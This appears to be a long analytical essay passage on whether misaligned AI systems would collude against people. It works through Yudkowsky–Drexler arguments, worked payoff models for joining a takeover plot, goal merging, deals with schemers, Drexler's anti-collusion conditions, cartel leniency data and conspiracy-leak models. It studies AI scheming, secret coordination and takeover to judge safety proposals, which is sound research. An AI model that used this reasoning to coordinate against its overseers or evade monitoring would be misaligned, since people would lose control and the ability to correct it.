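According to premise 5, AI systems with different goals gain little by cooperating against people, so most would have no reason to join a plot even if they fully understood it. Yudkowsky attacked this idea in 2022, in the comments on Drexler's revised online text about collusion. He imagined twenty systems, all much smarter than the people in charge of them, that would each get more of what they wanted by working together than by betraying each other. He saw "a certain hubris" in thinking that people could make them choose the worse outcome. Each system might consider the range of others it could be dealing with and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same, or the systems might find a method that nobody had foreseen.

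Yudkowsky thinks AIs with different goals would still have something to gain from cooperating, unless their goals were exact opposites or related in some equally exotic way. He thinks humans would be left out of the agreement because joining requires working out how the other parties reason, and people can't do that with a superintelligence. Anyone who could, he added, would not need an elaborate arrangement of many AIs, because they could negotiate with a single one.

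Drexler answered that none of this undermined his proposal, because he had claimed only that some arrangements of AI systems resist collusion. He thought that dismissing the whole approach required "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include one that defected from the group, and that weaker systems might well fail to cooperate. But he doubted that weak systems could do anything to protect the world from stronger ones that arrived six months later.

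Another participant made three objections. If misaligned systems have more or less random goals, they have no more reason to ally with each other than with people. Some of the twenty would probably be partly aligned, and they could form the core of a coalition that included humans. The rest would ally only for convenience, and their alliance would end once any member could overpower the others.

### Why conflicting goals leave room for a deal

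The same participant called the universe a zero-sum game for two AIs that want to rebuild it in different ways. A game is *constant-sum* if the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, and *zero-sum* if that total is zero. In a two-player game of either kind, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate.

Two AIs that each want the whole universe look like such players, but they aren't while people can still switch both of them off. Give each AI a payoff of 1 if it gets the universe and 0 if it doesn't:

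| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI takes everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second AI takes everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total changes with the outcome, so this is not a constant-sum game. Each AI would rather get rid of the humans and toss a coin for the universe, a gamble worth 0.5 to it, than be switched off and get nothing.

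It would be different if one AI wanted as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible. If winning were worth 1 to either AI, losing −1, and both being switched off 0, then an even chance of winning would be worth 0 to each. That is the same as being switched off, so neither would gain by conspiring. Yudkowsky thought that building such a pair on purpose would take far more control over AI goals than current training gives. The objector replied that reversing a goal is mathematically easy. Reversing the score used in training is easy, but a system may acquire a goal that differs from the score, and two systems trained on opposite scores might both come to care about staying switched on.

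The objector's better point is that humans are players too. Suppose three parties are dividing a prize worth 1, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. Two AIs agree to take half each. The humans can offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4. The abandoned AI can then offer the humans 0.5, and so on, because some pair can always do better than the current deal. This game is constant-sum, yet any two players gain by combining against the third. Nothing in it makes the two AIs natural partners. If the AIs usually end up together, it must be because they can make each other better or more believable offers than humans can.

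History gives only weak support to the idea that the better-intentioned coalition wins. The objector cited the Second World War, in which countries that answered to their citizens formed the stronger alliance. But someone replied that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much of the fighting that won the war in Europe. It had also begun the war in a pact of convenience with Germany. The pact broke in less than two years, but by then the partners had divided Poland. An alliance of AIs that was sure to collapse later could likewise overpower humans first.

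### What joining a plot would be worth

Whether a system should join depends on its chance of success, its share, its trust in the others and what it would get by staying loyal. The following example uses assumed numbers. A takeover succeeds with probability 0.6 if nobody breaks ranks. Success yields 0.8, where 1 is the value to a system of controlling everything, and the members share it equally. Failure yields nothing. A system that serves humans instead gets 0.05. Each of the n members thinks that any other member will stay in the plot with probability 0.95, independently of the rest, so

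expected value of joining = 0.6 × 0.95^(n − 1) × 0.8 ÷ n

With two systems this is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.228, more than four times the 0.05 each gets from humans, so they join. Their different goals don't stop them, because each can use its half for its own purposes. Even if they expected to fight afterwards and destroy half the prize, each would expect 0.114, still more than 0.05.

With twenty systems, the chance that the other nineteen all stay in the plot is about 0.377, and each system would receive a twentieth of the prize. Joining is therefore worth about 0.009 to each system, so they refuse. Most of the drop in value comes from dividing the prize, since joining would be worth only 0.024 even if the twenty trusted each other completely.

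If humans offer nothing, perhaps because they plan to replace all twenty systems with newer ones, even 0.009 is worth having, and all twenty join. Having many systems protected people only because each system gained something by staying loyal.

Finally, suppose the twenty are copies of one model that share a single goal and trust each other fully. A gain for one is a gain for all, so they don't need to divide the prize, and for this purpose they are a single system. If serving humans is worth 0.05 to their shared goal, allying against humans has a far higher expected value, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

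The systems would join only if there were seven or fewer of them. With seven, each would expect just over 0.05. If the economy's agents fell into five groups, each with a different goal, each group would expect 0.078 and join, however many instances it contained.

However, if value rises in proportion to resources, giving twenty systems the assumed 0.05 each would take 1, the entire prize. The last column below gives the minimum total humans would have to offer to make loyalty as attractive as the plot.

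| Systems | Goals | Trust in each other | Value of joining, for each | Total offer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Different | 95% | 0.228 | 0.456 |
| 20 | Different | 95% | 0.009 | 0.181 |
| 20 | Different | 100% | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| 20 copies | Shared | 100% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

If the systems trust each other completely, winning over twenty with different goals takes as much total reward as winning over twenty with the same goal. Having more systems reduces that total only when they doubt each other. However, humans might not have to reward them all, because one informant is enough to stop this plot. A reward of just over 0.024 would tempt any of the twenty to inform, unless that system had bound itself in a way that no reward could undo.

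The example also assumes that a plot is equally likely to succeed whatever its size. Two systems out of twenty would probably have less than a 0.6 chance of success, since the other eighteen could get in their way. A larger group might do better, but not by enough to matter here. Even if success were certain and the prize were 1, twenty systems that trusted each other at 95% would expect only 0.019 each.

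### Merging goals, reading code and predicting one another

AIs would need some basis for trust of 95% or more, but one proposal would remove the need for lasting trust. In the mailing-list message *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies. Companies can trade, which involves haggling and enforcing contracts, or they can merge, which avoids some of that but makes it harder to keep everyone working for the owners. AIs could merge without this second problem by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then handing over everything they had to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, and Dai thought this much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

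Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. AIs that couldn't merge might each rewrite themselves to pursue a combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that they did. This could stop once only two groups were left, because there would be no third party to check them. If Dai was right, AIs might have different goals only until they agreed to combine them.

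The weighted average is

combined value = w × (value to the first AI) + (1 − w) × (value to the second AI)

and choosing w is harder than it looks. Suppose one AI wants staples, the other wants paperclips, and they set w at one half. If a staple takes half as much wire as a paperclip, the merged AI gets the most from its wire by making only staples, and the second AI's goal gets nothing. Two AIs that didn't know which product would be cheaper might accept that gamble. Otherwise they would need a different weight or a more complicated rule, and they would have to bargain over it.

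A more basic doubt is whether neural networks could merge their values or verify each other's code at all. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out that an AI's values may not exist as an explicit formula that anybody could average, and that an AI might deceive the others about which code it is running. The online question *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. The code that runs a model is fairly short and reveals little about the model's goals. Those depend on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from them.

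Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superhuman systems would overcome this obstacle. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they suggest that AIs could redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy, or could jointly oversee the building of a third AI. Humans could not take part, because they couldn't tell a sound design from one that would cheat them. This argument is plausible for systems that understand minds far better than we do. But it gives no reason to expect such deals between the first systems capable of a serious plot, and the ability to coordinate may well improve gradually.

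Separate ownership is another obstacle to an alliance. A model's weights are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the company has good reason to hide them from a rival's AI, but it can examine its own model as much as it likes. Any technique that would let one AI confirm another's intentions could therefore help the owner find a plot first. Similarly, if AIs recruited each other by email, an investigator could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Progress that helps AIs trust each other should therefore often make them easier to supervise, provided their owners use it.

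Short programs differ because other players can read them. Suppose two players each submit a program that chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. The players then cooperate, and neither would gain by switching to another program. Game theorists call this a *program equilibrium*. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models play such games by writing programs. The models developed both cooperative and deceptive strategies, so readable code did not guarantee honesty. Such a program also binds a model only in what the program controls. Two AIs could use one to lock up money in a joint account, but it would not stop either of them from reporting the other.

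In the third method, AIs coordinate by predicting each other's choices, without messages or inspection. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* illustrates this with two criminals who know each other well. If the police question them separately, each can guess which alibi the other will choose, so their stories match. A third suspect whom they hardly know tells a different story and gets caught. Superintelligences would be like the two friends, according to the essay, because there is a best course of action for any goal in any situation, and better reasoners get closer to finding it. They would therefore come to reason alike, and each could predict the others from its own thinking. Each could even treat its own choice as settling theirs, as someone might when playing a game against an exact copy of themselves.

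The author thinks that no system would pretend to go along with the others and then betray them. A system that planned this would know that the others had reached the same plan, and that all of them would end up worse off, so all would drop it. But that shows only that they would be better off if none of them betrayed the others. The same is true of two prisoners who can each inform on the other, and prisoners often inform. The argument works for copies, whose choices really do match. Systems that learned to reason equally well could still have different information and goals, so somebody would have to show that their decisions were linked closely enough for the argument to apply. Current models often make the same arbitrary choices, such as naming the same favourite word, but matching on those is much easier than matching on a decision to risk being shut down.

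In the comments, a reader objected that a well-designed service would give a superintelligence no chance to do any of this. The system would receive one request, such as checking a patient's treatment plan, answer it within a tight time limit and then lose all memory of it. It would not know who had asked or whether anyone was watching. This is close to Drexler's remedy of restricting information. It works well for question-answering services but poorly for agents, because people want agents to remember earlier work and act for hours or days.

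### The colonial analogy

*A Common-Sense Case* considers these exotic methods plausible but unnecessary. It argues that powerful groups that hate each other often combine against weaker ones because they can communicate easily with each other. In its main story, two industrial nations reach the territory of a pre-industrial people and compete to colonise it. A clever local leader tries to play them off by offering each side help against the other. But the rivals meet each other far more often than they meet the leader, and they understand each other's hints. They soon see the scheme, use it as a bargaining chip in their other disputes, and make each other better offers than the leader can. Eventually they divide the territory between them.

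Others have drawn the same lesson from colonial history. European powers fought each other repeatedly, but the balance of power between them didn't stop them from taking over most of Africa and large parts of Asia and the Americas. In 1900 eight rival powers sent troops into China together to put down the Boxer Rebellion, and by 1914 several of them were at war with one another.

The story oversimplifies the history. A commenter on the essay replied that colonising nations mostly raced and fought each other, cooperating little, and that local peoples took sides. The choice of ally seems to have mattered, since the Cherokee, for instance, fared much better than the Pequot. Playing rivals off against each other also worked sometimes. Siam, which lay between British and French colonies, kept its independence but had to give up territory.

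If rival AIs each took what they could, people might lose control even if premise 5 were true and no two systems ever made a pact. The conquest of the Americas supports this more worrying conclusion. Hernán Cortés fought a rival Spanish force while conquering Mexico, and Francisco Pizarro's followers fought another Spanish faction over Peru. The conquerors won without allying with each other. Someone replying to *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* used these cases to ask how much coordination AIs would need at all.

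People train AI systems, run them in data centres and can replace them, whereas the peoples of the Americas had no such control over the Spanish. For now, this puts humans in a much stronger position than any colonised people. On the other hand, colonisers usually wanted local labour and trade, which gave the colonised something to bargain with, and sufficiently advanced AI might not need human labour. The essay's point about communication does apply to AI. Two AIs can exchange thousands of messages while a person reads one, so if their owners let them talk freely, they will have far more chances to find a deal.

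### Whether AIs would rather trade with people

Some writers expect misaligned AIs to bargain with humans instead. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts from an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and asks when it would still hold back. If people can punish theft, and punishing costs them less than putting up with it, the AI buys what it wants. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move their production to a rival's territory. The AI then compares taking everything once with taking a moderate share for ever, and it prefers the moderate share if

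δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets by taking everything now, T is the moderate share it could take in each period, and s is what it would get in each later period after people had left. The AI's patience, δ (delta), is how much a gain in the next period is worth to it today. If we assume S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI takes only the moderate share when δ is at least 0.5.

The same condition applies to a single AI with no rivals, except that s is low because robbed people stop producing. If the AI has only one chance to take anything, people can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the AI pays them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

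This is useful as a list of what restrains a strong party, but it can't support premise 5. Thompson names collusion between AIs as one way people could lose the option of leaving, so rivalry between AIs protects people only if the rivals don't ally. The later cases also assume that what people produce is worth having. Thompson argues that an AI would leave mundane work to humans because its own computing power has better uses. That explains why both sides could gain from trade while people keep their land and electricity, but not why a much stronger AI wouldn't take them to run more machines.

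One argument against such an alliance is based on property rights. AIs that could earn enormous wealth lawfully would have little to gain from robbing people, and much to lose if robbery became normal. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty, partly because younger people would wonder who was next. AIs would also become obsolete as newer ones arrived, so they too might want laws that protect owners who can no longer compete. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* replies that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. The property argument is strongest while AIs and people depend on the same courts, contracts and banks, because it would then be hard to rob one group without alarming the other.

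AIs might also leave people alone. Many stronger animals ignore weaker ones or live alongside them. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, apparently because the monkeys' presence makes it easier to catch rodents. Humans could probably wipe out jellyfish but find it easier to swim elsewhere. Greater ability makes it easier to avoid a rival as well as to destroy one, so it need not lead to more violence. But unlike jellyfish, humans can switch AIs off, and they own the power stations that AIs depend on. People have also destroyed many rainforest species without hostility, just because they wanted the land.

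Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory of war to AIs about as powerful as humanity. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Any peaceful split that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both. That is a reason to expect peace, but Goldstein explains that peace may fail if the sides disagree about their chances. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the two demands add up to at least 1.12, which is more than there is to divide. Such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind.

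People also could not trust AIs to keep a bargain, because AIs will probably keep getting stronger and might later be able to renegotiate it by force. Some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power. For example, an AI that agreed to keep its off-switch would give up much of its power to enforce the rest of the deal.

Goldstein is writing about deals between AIs and people, but deals between AIs face much the same problems. An AI may find its rivals' strength hard to measure, and a rival's next version may be much stronger. Even an agreement to settle a conflict by chance is worth little unless the loser will accept the result. Suppose one AI would beat another nine times in ten, and to avoid a costly war they agree to roll a ten-sided die with the same odds. If the stronger one loses the roll, it can attack anyway, so the weaker one's chance of defeat rises from 90% to 99%. Without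 some way to enforce the agreement, the weaker AI should refuse. Merging would solve this if it worked, so whether AIs can verify each other matters more than how much their goals differ.

People may be able to make AIs competing offers. An exchange of payment for evidence doesn't require either side to understand how the other thinks, which Yudkowsky assumes is necessary when he argues that humans can't join agreements between AIs. If an AI reveals a hidden flaw in a program, for example, people can check that the flaw is real, whatever the AI's motives. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs only have to act as though they can make deals, whether or not they have any inner experience.

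Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a possible contract with a *schemer*, a misaligned AI that secretly works against people. If the AI revealed its misalignment and cooperated, a foundation that furthers its interests would receive a donation. Most of the money would stay invested until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal, and the AI could then spend it on anything harmless. According to a summary of the proposal, AIs strong enough to take over would probably refuse, while earlier, weaker ones might accept because they have no better option.

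Humans might have to offer a strong AI a very large share of resources to keep it loyal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that has a 50% chance of taking over and values resources in proportion to their amount. It would want more than half the universe to stay loyal, and it might not believe the offer. Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to be averse to risk. For instance, an AI that valued resources by the square root of their amount would value a guaranteed quarter of the universe as much as a 50% chance of getting all of it.

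A misaligned AI might also refuse a deal because it expected a later model with the same goal to succeed where it couldn't. One suggestion in the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers* is to change major elements of training, such as the data, from one generation to the next. Each misaligned generation would then be less likely to share its successor's goals and would have more reason to accept a deal. This would be a practical use of diversity among AI systems, provided the changes in training altered their goals.

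All such deals depend on the AI believing the people who make them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that an AI has little way to tell a real offer from a test, because developers control what it remembers and much of what it sees. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that people can verifiably complete soon, so that the AI doesn't have to rely on a long-term promise. An AI in this position would find it just as hard to tell whether an invitation to conspire was genuine.

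## Conditions that make secret cooperation easier or harder

An AI that can't tell a genuine invitation to conspire from a trap has a good reason to stay out of plots. Premise 6, that a large joint plan is hard to keep secret, relies on difficulties like this one. How much these difficulties matter depends on the circumstances, and Drexler's work on collusion has the most specific account of those circumstances. It lists six conditions that make collusion easier and their six opposites, which make it harder.

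### Drexler's conditions, one at a time

The lists start with the number of parties. Three people can keep a surprise party secret more easily than sixty can.

The difficulty of secret cooperation also depends on whether one dissenter can ruin the plan. Having many AI systems protects people only from plans that need nearly all of them to take part. For example, a vault that opens only with three keys, each held by a different person, is safe as long as one keyholder is honest, and adding keyholders makes it safer. A smuggler who can choose among ten border posts needs only one corrupt guard, so adding posts makes smuggling easier. Suppose each person is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that every keyholder is corrupt is one in a thousand with three keyholders and one in ten billion with ten. The chance that at least one of ten guards is corrupt is 1 −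 0.9^10, or about 65%.

A reader of Drexler's 2022 text argued that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large one can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. Drexler asked whether the reader meant that larger numbers can never make collusion harder. The reader conceded that there are examples on both sides.

The third condition is similarity between the parties, which makes secret cooperation easier. Two brothers who grew up together can agree on a cover story more easily than an accountant and the auditor paid to find the accountant's mistakes. Drexler has in mind differences in the parties' histories and objectives.

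The fourth condition is how freely AI systems can communicate, since secret cooperation is harder when they can't exchange information. Drexler proposes limiting their communication to a few chosen channels, not cutting it off completely.

Repeated dealings help conspirators if each can see what the others did. Construction firms that bid for a town's road repairs every month can take turns winning, and the published results show whether anyone cheated. With a single contract and secret bids, a firm could promise to bid high and then bid low without being punished. The pricing experiments fit this, since hiding rivals' prices from AI sellers tended to lower prices.

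The last condition is *common knowledge*, which means that everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Drexler thinks collusion is easier when the other five conditions are common knowledge among the systems. For example, two night guards may each have noticed that the alarm is broken, but neither can count on the other to join a theft until each knows that the other has noticed too, and raising the subject is risky.

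Besides competing proposals and varied critics, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists other good engineering habits that make secret cooperation harder. Engineers limit the links between components to avoid unwanted dependencies. They often use a fixed model for a series of problems, so it treats each one as new. When they train a system for one task, they naturally give it information about that task and often leave out the wider circumstances.

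But the conditions can conflict. Yudkowsky objected that AIs built to catch each other lying have to think about other minds and deception. He guessed that people would be safer, though still probably doomed, with a single AI that worked on one engineering problem and never thought about minds. If he is right, giving systems opposed roles makes them less similar but also gives them strategic knowledge that Drexler would prefer them not to have.

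### Some arrangements or most arrangements

Drexler claims that some arrangements of AI systems resist collusion. If true, this would refute the belief that highly capable systems collude in every arrangement, but we still wouldn't know whether any other given arrangement resists collusion. Drexler gives reasons to think that a suitable arrangement is possible, but he hasn't demonstrated one with superintelligent systems.

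The claim about an open economy holds only if most of the arrangements companies actually build resist collusion, or at least most of those that could do serious damage. That depends on how buyers and sellers behave. A company that buys AI pays for extra reviewers itself, while much of the harm from a successful plot would fall on other people, so it may buy less protection than society needs even if it knows exactly what to buy.

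In the 2022 discussion, one critic raised four practical objections:

1. Copies of a model may have no reason to break ranks, because each may treat the others' choices as its own.
2. Companies will run many models on the open internet, where it is hard to limit what they communicate.
3. Language models learn from a large share of everything ever written, so they have most of their knowledge in common.
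4. One large model may do better than a combination of smaller ones with different training.

Drexler replied to each in the same way. Some sets of models might collude, some channels might be insecure, and some tasks might need large models with broad knowledge. In each case, one of the six obstacles to collusion might fail for some systems, but the others could still work. He didn't find this very worrying, though he thought anyone building such systems should take it into account.

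The critic answered that this standard was unhelpful. People have to choose which approaches to pursue, the critic argued, so it matters that collusion between copies is fairly likely and that nobody knows how to prevent it. Drexler agreed that people should weigh these concerns. He added that designers should sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information, and that limiting communication still stops copies from coordinating when they would first need to exchange information. He also said that many roles, such as proposer and critic, call for systems that are not copies of each other. He saw these measures as adding to efforts to make each system more trustworthy, not replacing them.

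Drexler's reply succeeds as a defence of his own thesis but is weak support for the broader claim, because the four objections often apply to the same system. A typical office agent may be a copy of a large, broadly trained model that works online, so several obstacles to secret cooperation fail together. The fourth objection has also held up fairly well, since Nogueira and colleagues found that no combination of models beat the best single model at programming.

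Another reader found Drexler's case convincing but thought it required careful design and many systems. This reader expected that with only two systems and no restrictions, collusion would become nearly certain as they approached superintelligence.

### How AI agents compare in 2026

The table compares a service that follows Drexler's second list with the agents that businesses and consumers ordinarily use.

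| Condition | Service built to resist collusion | Ordinary agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Many different models | Many instances of a few models |
| Effect of one dissenter | Any critic can expose a bad answer | Varies, and some plans need only a few agents |
| Similarity | Different training, opposed roles | Often the same model, with shared errors even across companies |
| Communication | A few chosen channels | Email, shared files and the web |
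| Repeated dealings | Separate questions, no memory | Long tasks, often with memory |
| Shared knowledge | Mostly what the task requires | Broad knowledge, probably including the debate about AI collusion |

The last four conditions mostly favour collusion. Communication is the clearest case, because agents are much less useful if they can't send messages or read web pages. Agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had a message board. Drexler's lists have been online for years, so models trained on web text have probably learned them.

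Some commercial practices do support Drexler's argument. Companies keep their customers' data separate for privacy, so agents working for different firms usually have no private channel between them. Many routine jobs, such as sorting invoices, involve no memory of earlier work. Buyers also have their own reasons to keep records of what their agents do. The market therefore produces some conditions that hinder collusion, but not reliably, and it is least reliable for the long, connected tasks in which agents could do the most harm.

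None of this measures how likely AI systems are to plot together. Office workers can email each other freely, but very few conspire to rob their employer.

### Paying conspirators to confess first

Human conspiracies offer some evidence about how Drexler's conditions work in practice. The best-documented are cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Under a *leniency programme*, the first member to report the cartel and cooperate with investigators can escape a fine. The United States introduced one in 1978 and strengthened it in 1993, and the European Union followed in 1996. Of the 66 jurisdictions the OECD surveys, 61 now have such a programme.

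The policy works by making members suspicious of each other. Suppose each firm gains 20 million from a cartel and faces a fine of 100 million if somebody reports it. Without leniency, a firm that confesses pays the fine too, so silence is always better. With leniency, confessing first is worth 0. If r is the chance that another member confesses, then

value of silence = 20 × (1 − r) − 100 × r = 20 − 120r

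A firm does better by staying silent only if r, the chance that at least one other firm confesses, is below one in six (about 17%). In a cartel of eleven firms, r is 18% if each of the other ten independently has a 2% chance of confessing. Each firm then has a reason to confess, even though all of them would do better if they all stayed silent.

The case files suggest that firms respond to leniency programmes. *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) studied cartels that the European Commission and the Spanish competition authority punished up to 2018. A leniency application started 75 of the 104 EU cases that fell under the programme, and 23 of the 27 Spanish ones. But the figures could look the same if leniency mainly exposed cartels that were about to collapse anyway.

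Borrell and colleagues therefore examined how long the detected cartels had lasted. In theory, a better policy first breaks up the weakest cartels, usually without anyone discovering them. The cartels that authorities then catch are more stable, so the average duration of detected cartels rises at first. It should fall later if the policy also shortens or deters new cartels. Spain introduced leniency twelve years after the EU, which provided a comparison group. Detected cartels lasted about 98% longer in the short run and about 57% less in the long run, as the theory predicts for a policy that works.

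Other studies have mixed results. According to Borrell and colleagues, Brenner found no rise in the number or duration of detected cartels after the EU's first leniency programme. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, analysed twenty years of American cases and found results consistent with better detection and deterrence. All these studies are limited because nobody knows how many cartels remain undetected. Borrell and colleagues say they can't rule out that leniency makes the hardest cartels more stable.

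The number of confessions is also inconclusive. Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). They recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 by the count in OECD (2025), before falling by 20% in 2024. A fall could mean that there are fewer cartels or that fewer members are confessing. Firms that confess may face lawsuits from their customers, which makes leniency less attractive.

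Researchers can see every cartel in a laboratory market, so these experiments avoid the problem of undetected cartels. Leniency usually reduces cartels in them, but less so when the players, typically students, can communicate freely. That supports Drexler's fourth condition. European cases from 1996 to 2020 give some support to the third, because members were more likely to report cartels with a more diverse set of corporate groups.

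One confession can also lead to others. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, found that an EU investigation made firms confess faster in other markets where one of the suspects was also part of a cartel, but not in the market under investigation.

A participant in the 2022 discussion applied similar reasoning to AI, arguing that people would stop using a model they caught lying, so each of twenty systems should tell the truth before some stranger among the other nineteen does. The argument is reasonable if the systems come from different developers and the one that confesses stays in use. It fails for copies, because two copies that expect to make the same choice have no reason to race each other, and both do better by staying silent. Amnesty also does little for the instance that confesses if its developer then retrains or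 retires the model. By contrast, a firm that confesses to a cartel can keep trading because its amnesty is set out in a published law that courts enforce.

### How long large conspiracies last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how quickly a conspiracy leaks as its membership grows. Grimes wanted to show that a faked Moon landing, for example, would have come out long ago. The model assumes that any leak from a member, deliberate or accidental, exposes the whole conspiracy. If N people are involved and each has a chance p of leaking in a year, then

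φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

chance of exposure within t years = 1 − e^(−φt)

The first line repeats the formula for independent informants, and the second adds time. To estimate p, Grimes took three scandals that insiders had revealed and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
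| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes used the lowest value of p, to favor the conspirators. With that value, a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years, according to the model. A conspiracy could have at most about 2,500 members to keep the risk of exposure below 5% for five years. With the FBI value of p, the limit would be 42 members.

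Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out an error in the treatment of conspiracies that shrink as members die. Grimes had put a changing leak rate into a formula for a constant one. As a result, the chance that a secret had *already* come out could fall over time, as if dead patients were coming back to life. Grimes accepted the point and published *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) that March, replacing φt with the total of φ over the whole period:

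chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

The results for a constant membership, including those above, did not change. The formula still gives odd results for very large groups, because φ can never exceed 1. For a million conspirators, it gives a 37% chance of keeping the secret through the first year, whereas multiplying their individual chances of staying silent gives 1.7%.

The estimates of p are a bigger problem than the mathematics. Commenters objected that a general figure can't be drawn from three cases, one of which has a value some sixty times the others'. Hagen (2022) adds in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that all three conspiracies came to light, and nobody can count those that didn't. Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, for instance, discovered the NSA's programme rather than devising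 it. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their work in medical journals.

Hagen's other main objection is that Grimes counted entire workforces, although a Moon hoax might need only a few hundred people who knew the truth. With 300 people, the model gives a 50% chance of exposure within about 565 years. But this calculation is unfair to Grimes, who also counted the whole NSA staff when estimating p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year. If only 300 of them knew about the surveillance, p would be a hundred times higher, and a Moon hoax with 300 insiders would have a 50% chance of exposure within six years. The model could still be useful if someone counted insiders the same way throughout, but nobody has those numbers.

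More members and more time mean more leaks among AI systems as well as people, but Grimes's estimates of p, the chance that a given member leaks in a given year, do not apply to AI. People leak out of guilt, to impress friends or because they are dying. An AI system may have none of these motives, but its owner can store its messages and read them years later. Grimes's model also assumes that leaks are independent, which is least realistic for copies of the same AI system.

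How long a secret must be kept matters even more. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's observation that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so later exposure doesn't mean they failed. With Grimes's lowest p, ten thousand people keeping a secret for one day would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being exposed. AI agents can work much faster than people, so a plot among them might need only hours of secrecy. Premise 6 is therefore more convincing for a slow build-up of power over years than for a sudden attack.

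An informant also has to be believed. Hagen points out that several people have seemed to confess to a part in the assassination of John F. Kennedy, but their confessions haven't settled the matter because there are also many dubious ones. AI systems often make false statements, so a true report of a plot could be mistaken for another error. A bank may stop reading its AI reviewers' alarms if fifty are false for every real one.

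## What gradual progress contributes

Whether AI systems would have to keep a plot secret for years or only for hours depends partly on how AI improves. Premise 1 holds that progress is gradual, so no system is far ahead of the rest. But "gradual" can mean several things:

- *Smooth growth*: capability rises in small steps, without jumps.
- *Small gaps*: no developer gets far ahead of its rivals.
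- *Enough time*: people have long enough, by the calendar, to notice a problem and deal with it.

Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose the best AI scores 170 on some scale of ability, and AI becomes able to take control from people at 200. In one future, the leading developer gains a point every week and its rivals gain half a point. Growth is smooth, but the leader reaches 200 in thirty weeks, 15 points ahead of everybody else. In another, someone publishes a new training method and every developer goes from 170 to 200 within a month. Nobody has a lead, but the jump is huge and people have hardly any time. In a third, one developer jumps to 185 overnight and keeps its method secret, and then nobody makes any progress for ten years. People have plenty of time, despite the jump and the wide gap.

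The inference in premise 1 is therefore mistaken if "gradual" means only smooth growth. The argument needs small gaps between systems to stop one from winning alone. It also needs smooth growth for weak attempts to come before dangerous ones, and time for people to act on what they learn from the weak attempts.

### Why gradual progress might protect people

The researcher Matthew Barnett compares AI systems with people, countries and companies. Wealth, military power and revenue are all very unequally distributed, but one party rarely holds more than 80% of the total. Barnett concludes that one AI, or one unified group of AIs, probably won't be able to take over the world while others have comparable power.

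A reader suggested comparing AI with biological species instead, among which humans hold nearly all the power. Barnett's comparison seems better while the gaps between AIs are small. Companies that fall behind can hire their rivals' staff and copy their products, which helps them catch up, but chimpanzees can't copy the human brain. The comparison with species would fit better if one AI got so far ahead that its rivals could no longer copy it.

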